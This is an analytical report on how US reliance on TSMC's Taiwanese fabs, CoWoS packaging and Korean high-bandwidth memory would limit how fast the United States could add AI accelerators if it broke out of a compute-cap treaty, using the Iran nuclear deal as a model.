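# Dependence on Taiwanese Chip Fabrication as a Limit on United States AI Breakout Capacity

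## What an AI breakout is and how an accelerator is made

An AI breakout occurs when a state, openly or secretly, exceeds the limits of an AI agreement it had accepted. The agreements under discussion would cap the number of accelerators a country may hold or the amount of computation it may use to train a model. An accelerator is a chip package built to train and run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A country breaking out of such a cap would want more accelerators quickly, and the United States would depend on Taiwan for them. American companies design most of the world's AI accelerators, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the processors inside them, and most of its advanced factories, or fabs, are in Taiwan.

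Breakout capacity is how much computing power a state could use after a breakout, and how quickly. Breakout time is the time from the start of the breakout to the capability that the signatories meant to prevent. The glossary in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time more broadly, to also include the time a country needs to carry out some forbidden AI activity. The two times can be very different, because a state with plenty of chips might start a prohibited training run within days and still be a year away from a dangerous system.

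### The Iran deal's one-year target

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear diplomacy, especially the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses it to mean producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Iran needed two to three months to do this before the deal, according to the agency's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and at least a year under it.

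Negotiators reached a one-year breakout time by limiting how fast Iran could enrich uranium and how much partly enriched uranium it held, because the time needed to produce a bomb's worth of material depends on both. The deal capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas at low enrichment and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, limited Iran to 6,104 installed centrifuges, with 5,060 of them enriching uranium. The year was a design target that the text of the agreement does not explicitly require, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2022). Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under Obama, later explained that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response".

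The margin disappeared after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran rebuilt its stockpile and its centrifuge halls. By March 2022, a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week. Returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran would have kept what it learned from running better centrifuges.

Breakout time was always a rough measure. The Arms Control Association stresses that it covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb, not the time needed for the metalwork, the explosives and the missile. It also notes that American intelligence expected Iran to use secret sites if it tried to build a weapon, a route that specialists sometimes call "sneak-out". In AI, the term "breakout" includes sneak-out. Counting accelerators has the same weakness as counting uranium, because producing a trained model also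 takes data centres, electricity and research.

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the Iranian design to an AI pause. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones, and set the limit so that the estimate is two to three years, rather than freeze AI at whatever level looks safe today. The estimate would be uncertain, so the margin is meant to ensure that the true figure is at least one year. Governments could permit a stronger model and fewer chips, or a weaker model and more chips, for about the same breakout time.

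*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how added chips shorten that time during a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both sides stop advancing their AI models, but their companies keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power given to research doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it started two years later, it would need 5.74 months, although the gap in capability would be the same. At month 18.9, the inspections needed to deter cheating begin to cost more than the agreement is worth to the parties. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the beginning, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

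The exact figures are not reliable because they come from an illustrative calibration with assumed national payoffs. The mechanism, in which chips that arrive during a pause shorten the time left to respond to a breakout, is more reliable. Gan focuses mostly on the lagging country and assumes a 12-month window for a breakout by the leader, presumably the United States. But Gan adds that if the leader's window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement becomes unsupportable sooner. Gan models this growth as a fixed exponential, but actual growth depends on deliveries from fabs, which can speed up, slow down or stop.

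### Installed stock and flow

Installed stock is the set of working accelerators that a country's companies and government already have. Flow is the number of new accelerators they receive per month or quarter. With a steady flow, the arithmetic of breakout capacity is short:

accelerators after *t* months = installed stock + (monthly flow × *t*) − failures and retirements

The two quantities roughly correspond to Iran's uranium stockpile and its centrifuges. But most of the American equivalent of the centrifuges is in Taiwan, whereas Iran had its own on home soil.

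Taiwan directly limits the flow of new chips. If its fabs stopped, deliveries would end once the half-finished chips had been completed and delivered. Taiwan has much less control over the stock of installed chips. With electricity and cooling, a GPU in a Texas data centre can run without TSMC's permission and would keep running even if TSMC ceased to exist. Taiwan matters to the stock only because it supplied those chips and would have to supply replacements as they fail or become outdated.

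The New York Times reported in July 2026, citing the research group Epoch AI, that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips and that the number would double roughly every nine months. The newsletter *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes the passage. Doubling in nine months means growth of about 8 per cent a month, so data centres were adding a net total of about 1.6 million chips a month, and rising. At that rate, nine months of deliveries would equal everything already installed. Chip counts also understate the growth in computing power, because a new accelerator does far more work than older ones.

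Taiwan's importance therefore depends on how long the breakout lasts. A breakout of two or three months would run almost entirely on chips already in American data centres. Over two years, at the growth rate just given, most of the computing power would come from chips made after the breakout began.

### The making of one accelerator

Nvidia's B200, a widely used accelerator from the company's Blackwell generation, illustrates how accelerators are made. Nvidia's engineers design it in the United States using specialised design software. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for that software, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration at each step of the AI supply chain. Nvidia owns no fabs, so it sends the finished B200 design to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others).

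TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. For the finest layers it uses extreme-ultraviolet light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each B200 needs two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, each about 800 square millimetres. That is close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, so Nvidia joins two dies instead of making a single bigger one. TSMC makes the dies on 4NP, a process in its 5-nanometre family. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, also has two dies but uses a 3-nanometre process.

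The world depends on Taiwan most at this step. The island probably has between 80 and 90 per cent of world capacity for chips at 5 nanometres and below. A recent figure has to be derived from TSMC's share, which Epoch AI puts at about 90 per cent, within a range of 85 to 95. TSMC is the only company that makes such chips in Taiwan, but it now makes some in Arizona too, so the island's share must be somewhat lower than the company's. People often put Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92 per cent. Akimitsu still repeats that figure in August 2026, but it comes from a source published in 2021.

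The logic dies sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from other suppliers. Each stack is a pile of ordinary memory dies wired together vertically so that data can reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart a B200 and found eight stacks from SK Hynix, a South Korean company (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025). The only other significant suppliers are Samsung, also South Korean, and Micron, which is American.

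The logic dies and memory stacks then go to advanced packaging, which joins them into one accelerator. TSMC's method is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), after the order of its steps. TSMC sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a wafer-sized connecting layer called the interposer, cuts that wafer into separate units, and mounts each unit on a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board. The B200 uses a variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry signals between neighbouring dies. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this kind of packaging at about 90 per cent. Packaging used to be the cheap, dull end of chipmaking. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that it now determines the whole device's bandwidth, power use and heat, and how many of the expensive dies end up in working devices.

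The last step is to install the accelerators in a server. TechInsights took its B200 from a server made by Supermicro, an American company. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many other servers, some of them in plants outside Taiwan. A large cluster also needs switches, network adapters and optical links so that its accelerators can work together on one model.

### Why the scarcest input sets the output

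A B200 without memory is useless, and so is a logic die that nobody can package. Monthly output therefore equals the smallest of three supplies:

output = min(logic, memory, packaging)

The rule works only if each supply is measured by the number of accelerators it would be enough for. Raw wafer counts can't be compared directly, because an accelerator needs more wafers of some kinds than others. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, records that one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of memory. A memory maker with twice as many wafers as the logic fab would therefore still be the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that total chip sales do not show whether memory, packaging or logic is limiting production, because two accelerators can use very different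 amounts of each.

The rule strictly holds only for a single chip design. If memory ran short, Nvidia could make more of a chip that needs less of it, such as the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes of HBM compared with the B200's 192. That would ease the shortage, but the accelerators would be weaker.

The rule also explains why paying more does little to make up for a missing input. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics: when the price of an input rises by 1 per cent, the cost of the product rises by 1 per cent times that input's share of the cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the two logic dies at $900. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, a B200 would cost about 14 per cent more to make, a small increase next to the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia charges for it. But Nvidia would have no B200s to sell if TSMC delivered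 no wafers.

### From wafers to accelerators

The conversion starts with geometry. Epoch AI leaves a 3-millimetre margin around the edge of the wafer, so the usable disc is 294 millimetres across. A common approximation for the number of whole dies that fit, with *d* for the diameter and *A* for the area of a die, is

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)

The first term divides the disc's area by the area of one die, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the rim. For an 800-square-millimetre die, this gives 85 − 23, or about 62 dies per disc.

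Not all of the dies work. Epoch AI models the yield, the share of good dies, at 40 to 70 per cent for dies this large, with 60 per cent as the likeliest value. That leaves 37 good dies, enough for 18.6 accelerators. (Epoch's cost figures of $17,000 a wafer and $900 for two dies imply a similar number, about 38.) Some packages then fail their final test, and the dies and memory inside are lost with them. Epoch put packaging yield for Blackwell anywhere between 65 and 95 per cent. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that Jun He, TSMC's head of advanced packaging, gave yields above 98 per cent for packages larger than the B200's. TSMC is describing its own work, so 95 per cent, the top of Epoch's range, seems a sensible figure to use. One logic wafer then becomes about 18 finished accelerators, or 8 with the worst yields in Epoch's ranges and about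 21 with the best.

Packaging wafers need their own conversion because the interposer is much bigger than a die. Notebookcheck gives the Blackwell package as 3.3 reticles. A roadmap that TrendForce reports puts four reticles at 3,320 square millimetres, so the package covers about 2,740 square millimetres, equivalent to a square with sides of 52 millimetres. At most 17 such squares fit in a simple grid on the usable part of a wafer. The cost figures give nearly the same result, since a $17,000 packaging wafer and $1,100 of packaging per chip imply 15 or 16 good packages. With 16 packages per wafer and a 95 per cent yield, one packaging wafer gives about 15 accelerators. Rubin's package is larger, at four reticles, so fewer will fit.

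Here is the whole calculation for an imaginary month. The supplies in the second column are invented round numbers.

| Input | Supply in the month | Needed for one B200 | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 10,000 | 2 good dies, at 37 per wafer | 177,000 accelerators |
| HBM stacks | 1,000,000 | 8 stacks | 119,000 accelerators |
| CoWoS wafers | 10,000 | 1 package, at 16 per wafer | 152,000 accelerators |

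All three results account for the 5 per cent of packages that fail. Memory limits output to 119,000. A new fab that doubled the supply of logic wafers would add nothing that month. A third more memory would raise output to 152,000, at which point packaging would become the limit. Only better packaging yield would raise output whichever input is scarce, because a failed package wastes all three.

### How long a new wafer takes

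These supplies are needed at different times. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. The memory must be ready when packaging begins, so it is also needed at least 8 weeks before shipping.

Epoch has used other values for logic. Its FAQ gives 12 weeks, and its fuller methodology gives 10, within a range of 8 to 14. The values differ partly because they have different starting points. The 10 weeks begin when a wafer leaves the fab and cover one to four weeks of testing and cutting, then about eight weeks of packaging, assembly and final tests. They exclude the wafer's time inside the fab, which is well over six weeks for a leading-edge chip. So 16 weeks is closer to a minimum than an average for a wafer that TSMC starts on the day of a breakout.

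For about the first four months, a country that broke out would receive only accelerators that were already in production. It could buy up finished ones sooner. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s, an older model, in inventory at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's accounts for late January 2026 show $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of unfinished products. Epoch estimates that about 70 per cent of those unfinished units had reached packaging, which would put them within about eight weeks of completion. The rest were bare logic dies that still needed memory and packaging.

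## The packaging and memory shortages of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, American chip designers had more money than their suppliers could turn into accelerators. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon raised their combined spending on chip components from $22 billion to $52 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Of the three main inputs, logic wafers were the easiest to get more of. CoWoS packaging limited output until early 2025, and then memory did. The United States would probably also have plenty of money if it broke out of a compute cap, so these two years are good evidence of how much money can speed up chip production.

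### How CoWoS works

The logic dies and memory stacks are tested before packaging. In the chip-on-wafer stage, TSMC bonds those that pass to the interposer, the layer that connects them, using solder joints called micro-bumps that sit a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. It then fills the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into units. In the on-substrate stage, TSMC or a partner bonds each unit to a substrate, which has wider connections that lead to the server's circuit board, and tests the result.

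Ordinary flip-chip packaging bonds the die straight to the substrate without an interposer, which is fine for a laptop processor. But a single stack of HBM3E, the memory in Blackwell chips, exchanges data over 1,024 parallel lines, so a B200 with eight stacks needs more than 8,000 of them in a very small space. The wiring in an ordinary substrate is too coarse for that. According to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026), the Taiwanese packaging company ASE claims that its rival to CoWoS has about 50 times the connection density of flip-chip packaging, and more than 200 times in a version with silicon bridges.

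A designer can avoid CoWoS by using ordinary graphics memory, as Nvidia did in its L40S. But this memory supplies data much more slowly, which makes the chip a poor choice for training large models.

### What a new packaging line needs

TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan illustrates how long it can take to add packaging capacity. TSMC bought the building from Innolux, a display panel maker, in August 2024. That December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a forecast of small-scale production by the end of 2025. *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, an article on the small technology site Borecraft, later forecast that the plant would pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. If both forecasts were right, TSMC needed about 16 months to get any output from an existing building and more than two years to reach high volume.

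The tools alone take at least seven to nine months from order to delivery, according to Chen's July 2026 report, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. TSMC orders early to avoid this delay. By October 2024 it had placed its orders for 2026, and its suppliers' delivery schedules for 2025 were almost full, according to TechPowerUp. Even with unlimited money, a new buyer would have had to wait or take somebody else's tools.

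The substrates come from other companies, mostly in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. They contain an insulating film called ABF, and one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, supplies nearly all of it. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, an analyst named ABF, alongside HBM and packaging, as a possible constraint on AI chips, according to 张's Chinese transcript in *台积电法说会*.

A packaging line also needs engineers who can raise its yield, and customers must approve its packages before they take them in volume. Even TSMC has had trouble with yield. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, CoWoS-L, the variant for Blackwell, began with lower yields than the older CoWoS-S, and a change to one of the masks (the stencils that print a chip's circuits) fixed the problem by late 2024.

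A packaging plant is cheap compared with a logic fab. TSMC's finance chief said in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for capital spending in 2026, with only 10 to 20 per cent of that for advanced packaging, testing, masks and other items. That is $12.8 billion at most. Buyers could easily pay more for packaging, as they could for logic wafers. In October 2026, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from Tom's Hardware, relayed an unconfirmed report of a price rise of up to 20 per cent, which would add about $220 to the cost of a B200.

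### How fast CoWoS capacity grew

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so these figures come from analysts and the trade press. The growth rates are calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (expected) | about 130,000 | 1.9-fold |
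| 2027 (target) | at least 200,000 | 1.5-fold |

The figure for 2026 comes from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese repost of a report by the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. TSMC originally planned 110,000 wafers a month, according to its equipment suppliers, who now expect more than 130,000. TrendForce relayed a similar range of 120,000 to 140,000 in June. The 2027 target of at least 200,000 may be low, since some in the market expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. But AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which translates a Taiwanese report from September, projects that TSMC won't reach 260,000 until 2028.

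Capacity has therefore grown about ninefold in three years, or slightly more than doubled each year. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported in May 2024 that TSMC planned slower growth, of 60 per cent a year. At that rate, capacity would have risen from the 2023 figure to about 59,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, a level that TSMC passed a year early. The October 2024 report on TechPowerUp, by contrast, forecast 80,000 for 2025, which seems to be more than TSMC reached.

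Doubling in a year seems a reasonable estimate of how fast TSMC can expand packaging when demand is very strong. Growth was faster in 2024, but it started from a tiny base. TSMC also achieved these rates with tools it had ordered long before, so after a sudden rush of orders in a breakout, packaging would at first grow only as fast as TSMC had already planned. New tools take seven to nine months, installation and customer approval take some time, and packaging and shipping the first chips takes eight weeks, so the extra accelerators would probably start to arrive about a year after the order.

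After that first year, growth might beat the record, because some of the delay was commercial caution. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that he discounts his customers' forecasts: "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. Chen found that equipment makers were still waiting that month for TSMC to divide up its orders and were worried that they would deliver late. A government could remove much of this hesitation by promising to buy the output, but the equipment makers would still have to build the tools.

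The number of accelerators grows more slowly than the number of packaging wafers because packages are getting bigger. At 15 B200s per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for almost 2 million B200s. But TSMC is now mass-producing packages of 5.5 reticles, compared with 3.3 for the B200. A wafer fits about ten of the larger packages, or 17 of the B200's. Each larger package provides more computing power, so computing power per wafer falls by less than the number of packages.

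TSMC also passes work to outside packaging firms, mainly ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, which have long done part of the on-substrate stage and have their own alternatives to CoWoS. According to the estimates TrendForce relayed, outside partners were adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, which would bring the industry's total to nearly 200,000. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026), which covered Wei's remarks in July, reported that these partners were still expanding. But ASE and SPIL do this work mainly in Taiwan, so it increases the supply of accelerators without making the United States less dependent on the island.

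### Who used the supply

Epoch AI estimated how much of each input the four American designers used in 2025. It began with the number of chips each company sold, which it inferred mostly from revenue, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then calculated the number of logic and packaging wafers and the dollar value of HBM needed to make those chips, allowing for dies and packages that fail.

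Finally, Epoch divided these amounts by its estimates of world supply:

- **Logic:** TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, divided by estimated prices and scaled up to include other foundries, gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- **Packaging:** A straight line between the year-end capacities in the table gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.
- **HBM:** Micron's estimates of the size of the market gave about $31.6 billion.

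Prices, yields and production times are uncertain, so Epoch ran the calculation thousands of times with different values and took the median. The four companies used over 90 per cent of the CoWoS and HBM supply but only about 12 per cent of the advanced logic.

AI chip designers would take most of the CoWoS and HBM supply even in a glut, because few others buy either, so their high share does not prove a shortage. It does affect how a company could get more. A company that wanted more logic wafers could outbid the makers of phone and PC chips. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers together, according to Epoch AI. CoWoS had almost no other buyers to outbid, so extra supply had to come from new production lines.

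In May 2026 Epoch AI gave a lower figure for the four companies' share of CoWoS, roughly 80 to 85 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the periods covered. Epoch's quarterly estimates put the share at 98 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. The share fell to 83 to 86 per cent for the rest of 2025, as TSMC's new lines opened, and the lower figure describes those quarters. The study that found over 90 per cent used a period that began about eight weeks before 2025, to match when chips sold in 2025 were packaged, so it included some of the tightest months and left out the last weeks of 2025, when capacity was largest.

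Epoch estimates the four companies' share of supply for the calendar year at about 87 per cent. It puts Nvidia's share at 377,000 wafers, or about 59 per cent, which implies a total supply of about 640,000 wafers. The four companies' share would then be about 557,000 wafers, or 92 per cent of the smaller supply in the earlier period. The difference in dates can therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the two estimates, although Epoch's calculations may also differ in other ways.

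According to Epoch AI, idle lines make up only part of the remaining 13 per cent, which also includes chips by designers outside the study, stock held by partners, and errors in the estimates. Some of the idle capacity was also the wrong kind. In mid-2025, inventory built up for CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed scarce.

The capacity figures are the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch took them from TrendForce and from the chip-industry site SemiWiki, where Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* marks the 2025 figure as an estimate. The DIGITIMES report later gave a similar figure for that year, 70,000. JP Morgan's estimates of the packaging wafers that Nvidia used in 2024 and AMD used in 2025 are within 6 per cent of Epoch's. For Google's chips in 2025, JP Morgan estimates 96,000 wafers and Epoch 81,000, perhaps because the bank includes other customers of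 Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips. These estimates may all draw on the same talk among suppliers, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they are accurate. Still, the gap between 12 per cent and around 90 per cent is far too large to be explained by errors in these estimates.

According to Shilov, TSMC announced in 2023 that it would more than double its CoWoS packaging capacity by the end of 2024. The packaging shortage eased in the second quarter of 2025. Relief took about two years even with eager customers, cheap plants and the most experienced company in the business.

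### The shortage moves to memory

The supply of HBM tightened as the packaging shortage eased. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 64 to 68 per cent of the world's supply throughout 2024, about 85 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 per cent in the fourth. One reason is that newer accelerators carry more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and its B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, to about $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market roughly doubled.

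In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, and Chinese companies stockpiled it before the rules took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month. At four stacks each, that would be enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. Once the controls applied, much of the HBM that China would have bought went to American designers.

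Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of component spending on AI chips in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Large customers were reportedly so short of memory that they offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to go in them.

The memory shortage worsened in 2026. By August, memory makers had reportedly allocated much of their 2027 supply (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). According to a Chinese account of the same report (鲍, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄*), buyers typically get 60 to 70 per cent of the memory they want, and many pay deposits to secure it.

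HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, so a manufacturer can make more of it by diverting wafers from those products. Much of this diversion has already happened. The chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese memory module company, expects HBM and AI servers to take about 70 per cent of DRAM capacity in 2027. The capacity left to divert is shrinking, and building new DRAM fabs takes years.

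SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as it can ship, and its output is "sold out" through 2029 (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026). That claim includes deals still under negotiation, while signed long-term contracts cover somewhat more than half of planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. With an operating margin of 80 per cent, SK Hynix also has an obvious interest in persuading customers to sign early. Howell, in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026), raises the opposite risk, that the industry will eventually build too much. The deposits are better evidence than the forecasts because buyers have committed their own money.

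According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia lowered the memory speed it required for its Rubin accelerators by 13 per cent so that more of the available HBM would qualify. A country trying to build AI capacity quickly could also stretch its supply this way.

### Why Korean memory is a separate limit

Most HBM comes from South Korea. SK Hynix makes its stacks there, at Icheon and Cheongju, and so does Samsung, whose main memory fabs are at Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong. Micron is American, but it has relied on fabs in Japan and Taiwan for its HBM and has done much of the stacking in Taichung, Taiwan. It is building new memory fabs in Idaho. SK Hynix plans a plant in Indiana to stack and package HBM, but the dies would still come from Korea.

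American accelerators therefore depend on both Taiwan and South Korea. If TSMC moved all its packaging to Arizona, the lines there would still need Korean memory. A war on the Korean peninsula, or a decision by Seoul to restrict exports, could stop accelerator production even if every fab in Taiwan ran normally. If Taiwan's packaging lines stopped, Korean factories could keep making HBM, but there would be few places to turn it into accelerators. Some HBM would also be lost, because Micron has plants in Taiwan.

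Stocks of memory would not last long. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips and assumes that HBM makes up about half of the raw materials for those chips, which implies about $1.4 billion of HBM. That is enough for roughly 450,000 B200s and equals about 12 days of world HBM output at the end-of-2025 rate.

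### All three inputs run short

Packaging became scarce again in 2026, while memory was still short. In June TrendForce reported a forecast that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from around 20 per cent to 10 per cent by the end of the year. A month later Wei said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about EMIB, Intel's competing method, and said he welcomed it because it would help TSMC sell more logic wafers.

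By September wafers were short as well. TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all short, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. In October demand still exceeded supply and chipmaking tools were also scarce, according to the summary of TSMC's next earnings call in AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. In 2025 a buyer who secured enough memory and packaging could still get logic chips. A country that broke out at the end of 2026 would have to expand its supplies of memory, packaging and logic chips together, and Rubin's move to 3 nanometres has made logic chips harder to get.

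## TSMC's Taiwan fabs and the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers

Logic wafers were fairly easy to get in 2025, when the four big American designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced supply. They became scarce in 2026 because nearly every AI accelerator moved to the same process, TSMC's 3-nanometre N3, which until then had mostly served phones and PCs. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), Nvidia moved with Rubin, Google with the seventh generation of its TPU, Amazon with Trainium3 and Meta with its MTIA chips. AMD had already switched.

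A Rubin server uses N3 for its accelerators, its Vera CPU and the switches that connect the accelerators, and some HBM stacks now have an N3 die at the bottom. Most high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to N2, the 2-nanometre generation. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), AI customers and phone and PC customers therefore wanted N3 wafers at the same time.

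TSMC was short of capacity partly because it had invested cautiously. Its capital spending was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its N3 lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and around 100 per cent by the end of the year, sometimes higher because TSMC postponed maintenance. In November 2025 Wei, the chief executive, said that demand for advanced wafers was about three times what the company could make. In October 2026 he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

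### N3 and N2 capacity

Like the packaging figures, these capacity figures are outside estimates. They come from Taiwanese newspapers and their contacts among TSMC's suppliers. The first and last rows are from *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), and the middle two are from *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (TrendForce, 2026). The year-end row combines both sources.

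| Date | N3 wafers per month | N2 wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | production just starting |
| First half of 2026 | nearly 150,000 | 50,000–60,000 |
| Early fourth quarter of 2026 (expected) | 180,000 | over 80,000 |
| End of 2026 (expected) | 180,000 | 90,000–100,000 |
| Mid-2027 (expected) | 210,000 | 110,000 |

These numbers could easily be 10 per cent out. TechNode (2026), for example, gave N3 capacity as 160,000 to 175,000 wafers in the second quarter of 2026. Forecasts have been less accurate. In November 2025 JPMorgan expected N3 to reach 145,000 at most by the end of 2026, according to Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* (2025), and TSMC seems to have exceeded that by about a quarter. Even so, N3 capacity grew by only about 45 per cent in 2026, while CoWoS packaging capacity nearly doubled.

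Until the second half of 2027, all of this capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC plans to start making N3 wafers in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. The main projects on the island itself are:

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu, two fabs | N2 | began in late 2025, expanding through 2026 |
| Kaohsiung, three fabs | N2 | began in late 2025, expanding through 2026 |
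| Tainan, new fab | N3 | first half of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | N3 | first half of 2028 |
| Central Taiwan Science Park | 1.4 nanometres | second half of 2028 |

TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 张. It plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging fabs in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next several years. The company keeps its newest process in Taiwan at first because the production engineers need to work closely with the researchers who developed it.

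### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use existing N3 lines. The machines that print iPhone processors can print Rubin dies with a different set of masks, so TSMC could switch some production from phone chips to AI chips with the next wafers it started. The extra accelerators would begin to ship at least four months later.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips, including CPUs and network chips for AI servers, take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026. Phones take about 437,000 wafers over the year, or roughly a quarter. Moving 5 per cent of those phone wafers to AI would produce about 100,000 more Rubins, and moving 25 per cent would produce about 700,000. The world's data centres were adding a net 1.6 million AI chips a month in mid-2026. By number of chips, even the larger shift would equal less than two weeks of that growth, though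 a Rubin does far more computation than the average chip in that total.

The estimate implies six or seven Rubins per wafer, about a third of the 18 B200s that a Blackwell wafer yields. The number is most likely this low because the estimate also includes the N3 wafers needed for CPUs and switches. At the same rate, switching every phone-chip wafer to Rubins would yield about 2.8 million a year, if there were enough memory and packaging to finish them.

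A country that breaks out will soon be able to divert far fewer N3 wafers from other products to AI, because AI companies will already be buying most of the supply. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use 86 per cent of N3 output in 2027, as phones move to N2 and AI chip designers crowd out other customers. Diverting all the N3 wafers used for other products would have raised AI's supply by about two-thirds in 2026, but would raise it by only 16 per cent in 2027.

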